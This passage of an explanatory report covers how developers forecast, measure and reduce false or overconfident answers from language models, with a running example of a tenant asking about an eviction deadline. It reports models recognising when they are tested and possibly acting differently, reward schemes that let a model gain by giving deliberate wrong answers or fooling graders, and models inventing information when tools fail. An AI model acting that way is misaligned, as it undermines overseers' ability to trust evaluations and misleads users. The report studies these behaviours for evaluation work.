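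The audit team also needs several examples of a behaviour before it can recognise a pattern. For the check after GPT-5.4's release, the team assumed it would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. After allowing for chance and for up to ten unknown behaviours, the team could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 0.003%. That threshold is nearly seven times the one the rule of three gives for the same sample size. In a service that gives a hundred million answers a day, a new kind of failure could occur more than 2,800 times a day and still be below the threshold.

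### From misconduct to mistakes

Two of the tracked behaviours are close to factual error. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's own written reasoning indicates otherwise, and "concealing uncertainty" means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as settled. For both, the simulation's forecast was less accurate than assuming no change. The forecast implied that fabrication would fall by half from GPT-5.2's live rate, but the actual rate rose by a fifth.

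Most hallucinations probably belong to neither group. If a model has learned the wrong appeal deadline, its reasoning will contain no hint of the error, and a grader can discover it only by checking the law. OpenAI estimated that 4.8% of GPT-5's answers contained a major error, or 4,800 per 100,000, which is about fifteen times the rate of fabrication in GPT-5.4. The two figures come from different models and graders, but mistakes like the wrong deadline are very likely a larger problem than fabrication.

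OpenAI says deployment simulation could forecast any property of a model in use. Its method of choosing prompts can certainly be used for factual errors, and OpenAI's factuality test for GPT-5 already used prompts representative of real conversations. The simulation would add a forecast that the company checks after release. Because major errors are common, a sample of 10,000 conversations would be enough to estimate their rate to within about half a percentage point, if the grader was accurate.

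The forecasts' accuracy does not carry over to factual errors. A forecast off by a factor of 1.5, the typical error across these behaviours, would put a true rate of 4.8% at 3.2% or 7.2%. That range is wide enough to hide most of the improvements OpenAI has advertised between models. There is also no evidence that factual errors would be as predictable as misconduct.

Search makes the problem harder because many factual answers now depend on web pages, and a replay in June may turn up different pages from those a user would have seen in March. Williams and colleagues handled a similar problem in coding tasks by having another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses. A judge model that had to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50%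 expected from guessing. Without those resources, the figure was 11.6%. The same approach might work for search, but realistic simulated results might not mislead a model about housing law in the way the real ones would.

### Whether the model notices the test

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. GPT-5.2 recognized most tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file with a particular name. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out the model.

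In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. A forecast requires a new model to continue the old model's conversations, which may look less natural. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the identity of the model behind a conversation affects how much the conversation seems like a test to other models. The effect persisted after the researchers regenerated up to nine of the final messages, whereas deployment simulation regenerates only one.

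Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues had 12 models read 746 transcripts and measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

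OpenAI has since replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra also committed 53% fewer severe misaligned actions than its predecessor, or about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown this awareness. The awareness OpenAI detected therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though a model may recognise a test without its reasoning showing it.

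Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI has written that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

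The danger that a model will behave differently when it suspects a test is probably smaller for factual accuracy. Suspicion may lead a model not to lie, but it doesn't help the model recall a fact it never learned, such as a deadline. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in only about 1% of transcripts from two question-answering tests, compared with 62% to 76% in the two groups of alignment tests.

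A model can answer more carefully in a test than it does with users, by reasoning for longer or hedging more. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model the same tasks in test-like and everyday wording. The test-like wording lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters or more, with limited or inconsistent gains in accuracy. Wording that praised caution made the model hedge more and make fewer confident errors. A test that seems to reward caution could therefore make a model look less prone to confident falsehoods than it will be with users. However, this evidence comes from a single model, much weaker than current ones.

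### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the failure rates with those in live use.

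The forecasts were more accurate than the age of the data would suggest. Williams and colleagues report that WildChat forecasts for three of the models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method could also help compare different companies' models, since anyone can run the same conversations through all of them. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers, though they used an OpenAI model as the judge and warn that it may have favoured its own family.

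The public version looks much weaker for factual errors. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six behaviours, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, as most relevant to tasks that involve tools or many steps. The forecasting errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's raw reasoning, and withholding it from the grader roughly tripled the forecasting error for concealed uncertainty. An outside group concerned about false answers would do better to keep the WildChat questions and check the replies against reliable sources.

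### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When a failure is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, testers can estimate how likely it is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each test question, the probability that the model will produce a particular bad answer. A model that answers a question safely in one test might still give a dangerous answer once in every ten thousand attempts. Testers can estimate this probability by asking the question many times, or by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a specific answer.

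The few questions most likely to make a model fail often account for most of the risk, and a larger pool of questions will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert the probability *p* of failure on each question into a score, −log(−log *p*). They found that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger pools.

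Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the worst question in a hundred has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, for a tenfold increase in questions. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with each tenfold increase, the worst question in ten thousand would have an exponent of about 2.7 and fail about once in 460 attempts. The worst in a hundred thousand would fail about once in 60. The testers could therefore forecast a serious weakness even if they saw no failures during the test.

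Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to give a warning but not to guarantee that a failure will happen fewer than some small number of times a day. Their longest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 questions to a hundred million would take five.

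They did not test factual errors. Testers must specify the bad answer in advance, so the method would suit a rare, narrowly defined falsehood, such as presenting a lethal dose as safe. It would add little for common mistakes. A model that has learned a wrong deadline may repeat it nearly every time, so even a small test will include questions the model almost always gets wrong.

Testers can also oversample the conversations where a dangerous error is most likely and correct for this afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions of their method. If 1% of questions concern drug doses, 100,000 clean answers to those questions would lower the estimated upper limit on lethal recommendations about doses from 3,000 to about 30 a day in the hundred-million-question service. But the testers would have to know which subjects are dangerous, and they would learn nothing about lethal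 advice on subjects they hadn't sampled, such as gardening.

### What no earlier conversation contains

Every method so far assumes that future questions will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. In the GPT-5 series, changes in users' conversations between models caused smaller forecasting errors than flaws in the simulated environment did, but Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large jump in capability. People who find that a new model can read a lease may start asking it whether to sign one, and the old model's conversations will contain few such requests. Adding a tool or connecting the model to another company's service can also change what people ask.

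A forecast can also go out of date while the model stays the same. In earlier GPT-5 releases, typical behaviour varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than between successive models. OpenAI was changing its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so not all of the variation came from users. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent conversations, which shortens the delay between the sample and the release but can't remove it.

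Nobody can replay a question about an event that hasn't happened yet, such as an election result or a drug recall. The facts can also change while the question stays the same. Suppose the tenant's state had a thirty-day limit for appeals when the developer ran its simulation, and then, a month after the release, cut the limit to ten days. Even if the developer had replayed her exact question and the grader had rightly marked "thirty days" as correct, that answer would be wrong after the change.

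## Making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy

A confidence figure attached to each answer could help the tenant judge whether "thirty days" is wrong, which even a perfect forecast of the model's overall error rate can't do. If the model gave that answer only a 40% chance of being right, she would have a reason to check the court's website. But the figure helps her only if answers given at 40% are right about 40% of the time.

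### Two ways to score confidence

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *q*, a share *q* of the answers it gives at that level are correct:

P(correct | confidence = *q*) = *q*

The definition always refers to some set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on housing law.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model falls short. Testers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here are 100 invented answers:

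| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105, so this model's confidence is off by about 10 points on average, always because it is too high.

ECE has two weaknesses. It changes with the width of the groups, and a model can get a perfect score even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The model above got 61 of 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had stated 61% confidence every time.

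The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term in the second line depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The model in the table scores 0.211, which is better than the 0.238 scored by the one that always states 61%. However, the second term shrinks as answers become more reliable, so a model can also improve its Brier score just by being right more often.

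### Getting a figure out of a model

Testers can read a language model's confidence directly from the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" serves as the confidence in answer B. This works less well for open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Testers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence. Commercial developers often don't give outsiders access to these probabilities.

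Anyone can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes one extra line in the prompt, but the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates its answer, and the number may depend on how the request is worded.

The third approach is to ask the same question many times and measure agreement. If 14 of 20 answers give the tenant thirty days, in whatever wording, the confidence is 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used a second language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form before counting. The drawback is that the model has to generate 20 answers to get one.

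### How post-training makes models overconfident

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models could sometimes judge whether their own answers were true, and whether they knew an answer at all, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites that work and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, among others, for the repeated finding that pretraining generally leaves a model's token probabilities well calibrated, but post-training makes their calibration significantly worse.

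Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for the first half of the pattern. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model gave the same answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time, it could improve its pretraining score by shifting some probability to other answers. Pretraining should produce such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts answering, how likely it is to give each answer.

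In tests on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Post-trained models were not, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step, presumably because a model can't predict its answer before doing the reasoning.

Post-training usually lacks this pressure towards calibration. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess scores as high as a known answer, and a confident error scores no lower than an admission of doubt. In training that uses human ratings, the automated judge that stands in for the raters often scores confident wording higher, whether or not the answer is right. However, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on worked examples restored calibration in a small Qwen model that reinforcement learning had made overconfident.

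### Confidence in recent models

The best recent models can state useful confidence figures, at least on some questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were mathematical, and a quarter concerned physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone overturns a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

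Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every answer, right or wrong. Nearly all the confidence levels it stated were either close to 25% or above 80%.

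The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (82.7% accuracy), tied with Claude on Brier score to three decimal places. Flash-Lite is better evidence that calibration doesn't always improve with each release, since it was less well calibrated than Google's older 2.5 models.

Calibration is much worse on harder questions. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test of expert knowledge with some errors in its answer key, also records each model's stated confidence. It reports a version of calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. When the exam came out in early 2025, models had calibration errors above 80 points and answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. By late November 2026, the ten most accurate entries answered 36% to 55% correctly, and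 the nine with published calibration errors had errors of 20 to 57 points.

These errors probably exaggerate everyday overconfidence, because the exam includes only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If testers kept only those 100, the model would appear to be 90% confident and never right. The effect is weaker for newer models, which were not used to select the questions, but mistakes in the answer key can still make a justifiably confident model look overconfident.

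The two leading models on ConfidenceBench were among the poorly calibrated models on this exam. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), lists Scale's February calibration errors as 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On ConfidenceBench, Claude had if anything been underconfident on all four kinds of question. A company that measured calibration only on easy questions could therefore be badly misled about its model's calibration on difficult ones.

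### Rewarding honest confidence

Since a right-or-wrong reward encourages overconfidence, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. Its reward is:

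*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one at full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

This might seem to invite cheating, since a model could give an answer it expects to be wrong, state 0% and collect a perfect calibration score. Some algebra shows that cheating doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to:

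*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The best choice of *q* is again *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². This reward grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At *p* = 0.6, an honest attempt earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberate error earns nothing.

Giving the Brier term too much weight relative to the other part of the reward encourages deliberate errors. With the Brier term alone, the honest attempt would earn −0.24, so the deliberate error would score higher. Doubling the weight of the Brier term makes cheating worthwhile whenever *p* is below one half. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards are safe in general and showed that models trained on ordinary datasets learn to cheat selectively when the reward allows it.

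Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question but removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

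| Model | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model got 37% of the familiar questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had stated complete certainty in every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

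The unfamiliar questions are a better test of the reactive view, because its proponents expect harm from questions that nobody foresaw. On these questions, RLCR more than halved the calibration error produced by the right-or-wrong reward, but the model's stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. A version trained on mathematics was slightly worse, at 25 points. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are often still high, and that the model may give high confidence to answers that contradict each other. RLCR was also only slightly better than the separate confidence model on unfamiliar questions, though that approach requires running two large models instead of one.

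Researchers disagree about whether training for calibration makes models less accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training for accuracy and calibration together noticeably weakens a model's performance. The main RLCR results don't support this, but the results from one variant do. Damani and colleagues gave a mathematics model worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR, and its ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.25 to 0.18 while its accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Newer methods such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning, are designed to reduce this trade-off.

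RLCR also leaves about as many wrong answers as before, but it attaches lower confidence to them. Someone still has to act on those lower scores. The company could use a low score to trigger a second check or make the model decline to answer, or it could show the score to the user.

### Calibrated on average, wrong about evictions

A model can be well calibrated overall but dangerously overconfident on one subject. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If 50 of the answers concern eviction deadlines and only 20 of those are right, a tenant who asks about a deadline sees "90%" on an answer that has a 40% chance of being correct. The company deploying the model would notice only if it measured calibration for housing law separately, which requires it to suspect a problem there and to have enough graded answers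 on the subject.

Some errors also come with high confidence, however the company obtains the confidence figure. A model that learned the thirty-day limit from many outdated websites may repeat it in all 20 attempts. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) note that checks based on uncertainty often fail in such cases. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods of detecting and reducing hallucination and found that the detectors flagged confident errors less often than answers that already warned the reader by expressing doubt.

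### How readers respond to doubt

Readers can also misjudge how likely a model's answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read language models' explanations of their answers, without seeing the models' internal confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated the accuracy of answers with standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

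Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated more accurately how likely each answer was to be right, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that readers can use accurate expressions of doubt. But participants were asked to judge whether each answer was right, and someone asking a model about an eviction notice they have just received may read much less carefully.

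*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports an experiment in which bilingual participants, 45 for each language paired with English, saw difficult geography questions and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. Participants relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English answers and 15% of its Japanese ones. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough chance of 7% in English and 12% in Japanese that a strongly worded answer is false and a reader relies on it. This estimate assumes that people rely on false answers as readily as true ones, and it combines rates from different questions.

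Hedging reduced reliance, but how much depended on the language. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. Bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges protected them less than an English speaker might expect. A company that tuned its warnings on English-speaking users could easily overestimate their effect in other languages.

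A plain answer, which doesn't indicate how confident the model is, may be the riskiest kind. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, and that models rarely express confidence unless prompted. If the chatbot tells the tenant "You have thirty days", she will probably take it as certain, even if the model would have put the chance that it was right at 40% had she asked.

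## Training models to decline when they do not know

If a model assigns only a 40% probability to "thirty days" being right, it could decline to answer and send the tenant to the court's website. Checking the website would take her a few minutes, while relying on a wrong answer could lead to her losing her home. The main reply to the claim that false answers are inevitable is that a model can decline to answer. The mathematics behind that claim shows which errors a model could avoid this way.

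### Why facts seen once produce errors

Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a pretrained model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can work out the plural of a noun it has rarely seen, but not the birthday of a person it has never read about.

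The argument borrows a statistical estimate from Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species. Turing's method uses that 20% share as the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements would concern people the model hasn't read about. A model that imitates the text closely will produce such statements about as often. It can only guess the dates, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

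The 2023 framework is narrow. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it has no prompts, and it counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text contains it. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by stating a truth that Wikipedia lacks. In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues published the paper behind OpenAI's announcement about why models hallucinate, which adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they proved that with at least 99% probability:

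error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share whose question appears with an answer only once. The number of possible wrong answers is *m*, which is 364 for a birthday, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. With 100 million examples and *s* at 20%, the two middle terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, so a model with *δ* near zero must get at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some training method can keep the error rate to about 20% in this case, so the bound is close to exact.

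"Why Language Models Hallucinate" extends the argument beyond birthdays by comparing writing statements with checking them. If a model wrote only valid statements, people could use it to sort valid statements from invalid ones by accepting those it rates as likely. So if the training text gives no way to sort them, any model that imitates the text will write some invalid ones. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting an even mixture of valid and invalid statements.

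Rare facts are only one source of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. The better model fixed the mistake without abstaining. Models also copy errors from their training text, though the proof assumes that text has none. The tenant's thirty-day deadline may well be such an error.

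### How abstention escapes the bound

A model can avoid the bound by departing from its training text, which makes *δ* large. Pretraining discourages this, because a model scores better when it imitates the text more closely, but post-training does not have to. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a program that looks up stored answers to a list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

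Xu objects that a machine which answers only what it has memorised is just a database. That is a fair criticism of that example, but a company can build a model anywhere between a database and a model that always guesses. The practical issue is how many right answers users lose for each wrong answer they avoid.

A model can also escape the bound and give accurate confidence figures. *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the training text, so a model could decline far more often than people do in that text and still be right on 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence.

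### Why models guess anyway

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in the autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models keep guessing when they do not know because of the way developers test them. A right-or-wrong test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so even a blind guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale can still place "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. A developer that picks the model version with the best benchmark scores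 will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward creates the same pressure more directly, and can make a model abstain less often. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to be overconfident or trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA are consistent with this. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained heavily with reinforcement learning, left at most about 1% of the questions unanswered when they couldn't search the web, while GPT-4o left about 4% unanswered.

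That difference is small, and the three models differ in many other ways. The case that models have an incentive to guess is very strong, because it follows from simple arithmetic. It is much less certain how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from trying to raise benchmark scores.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Changing the scoring changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average:

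*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*, so the model should answer only if:

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

The tenant saves a few minutes if the model answers correctly but loses her home if it answers wrongly. If she considers that loss 500 times as large as the gain, the model should answer only when it is more than 99.8% sure. This assumes that she checks the court's website when the model declines. If she instead gives up and files nothing, declining harms her as much as giving the wrong date, and a rough answer such as "it may be only a few days, so call the court this morning" would help her much more.

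Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each test's instructions. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. (They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They want this in the mainstream tests that companies already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would be outnumbered by dozens that still reward guessing. Stating the threshold also makes comparisons fairer. A single model can do best at every stated threshold, but if the penalty is unstated, either a cautious model or a bold one can do best depending on the penalty assumed.

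The same scoring shows how much abstention affected scores in the GPT-5 series. The table applies it to OpenAI's SimpleQA results without web access, in points per 100 questions. The unanswered share is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 15 | −65 |
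| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, their scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75*k* and 22 − 26*k* respectively. These are equal when 49*k* = 2, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right answer. Because the published figures are rounded, the true break-even point could be anywhere from 2% to 6%.

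The newer model also chose well which questions to decline. If o4-mini had skipped half the questions at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers, but gpt-5-thinking-mini had only two fewer right answers than o4-mini. Some of this difference could come from better knowledge rather than better judgment, since they are different models. gpt-5-thinking-mini still should have declined more, because with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored below zero, which is the score for answering "I don't know" to every question.

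With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the small model scores higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much more knowledgeable model from the same family, which declined only about one in nine of the questions it failed to answer correctly. All four models would have scored higher if they had declined every question.

Declining when unsure is easier to justify on hard questions than in everyday use. Suppose a model declines whenever it is unsure, and this removes 80% of its wrong answers but also 10% of its right ones. On hard questions where it would otherwise give 75 wrong answers and 24 right ones, it would avoid 60 errors and lose about two right answers. That is worth doing if an error does just 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. A company that applied this 4% figure to everyday use would be badly misled. Suppose 48 of 1,000 everyday answers contain a major error, which is about the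 rate OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking. The model would then avoid 38 errors and lose 95 right answers, so an error would have to do about 2.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. As models improve, they will lose more right answers for each error they avoid by declining, unless they also get better at judging what they know.

### Teaching a model to abstain

The simplest training method is to show the model examples of good abstention, but the right examples differ between models because they depend on which questions each model can answer. If human writers answer "I don't know" to questions the model could have answered, they teach it to withhold correct answers. If they supply answers the model could not have given, they may teach it to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates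 at first and raise them later.

Refusal-aware fine-tuning avoids this by testing the model first. In R-Tuning, an early version of the method, the developer asks the model questions with known answers and sorts them by whether it answered correctly. The developer then trains it to express certainty on the questions it got right and uncertainty on the ones it got wrong, hoping it will learn to recognise new questions it can't answer. But the sorting goes out of date if the developer later teaches the model new facts, and the model may go on declining questions it can now answer.

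A developer can instead build the scoring rule into reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for an error. Abstaining then earns more on average than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below *k*/(1 + *k*). But this reward can also teach the model to abstain from every question. If *k* is 1 and the model is right 30% of the time, always answering earns an average of −0.4 per question, while always declining earns 0. The model may learn to always decline before it learns to tell which 30% it knows.

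A three-way reward also fixes the confidence threshold for answering during training, so the model is equally cautious about film trivia and drug doses. Training the model to state a numerical confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, lets each company that uses it choose a threshold later. Companies could also set the threshold in the prompt if the model had learned to follow it.

In a related method, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that wasn't available. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's web browser or made it return error codes, because earlier models had invented information when a tool failed. OpenAI also removed the images from questions that asked about them.

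The table compares gpt-5-thinking with o3. The first three rows give the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, for instance because the model described an image that was not there.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
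| AbstentionBench, failures to abstain | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The gains are large where the test resembles the training, but much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions. Most likely, gpt-5-thinking learned to admit particular kinds of failure better than it learned to recognise ignorance in general. However, the card doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models also differ in other ways.

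OpenAI chose these settings because its earlier reasoning models had especially serious problems in them.

The improvement was not very durable, as GPT-5.2 showed when it invented answers about missing charts. That test may have been harder than the one in the table because it required a strict format, but a company can't assume that a model that once learned to abstain will keep doing so.

### Questions with no answer

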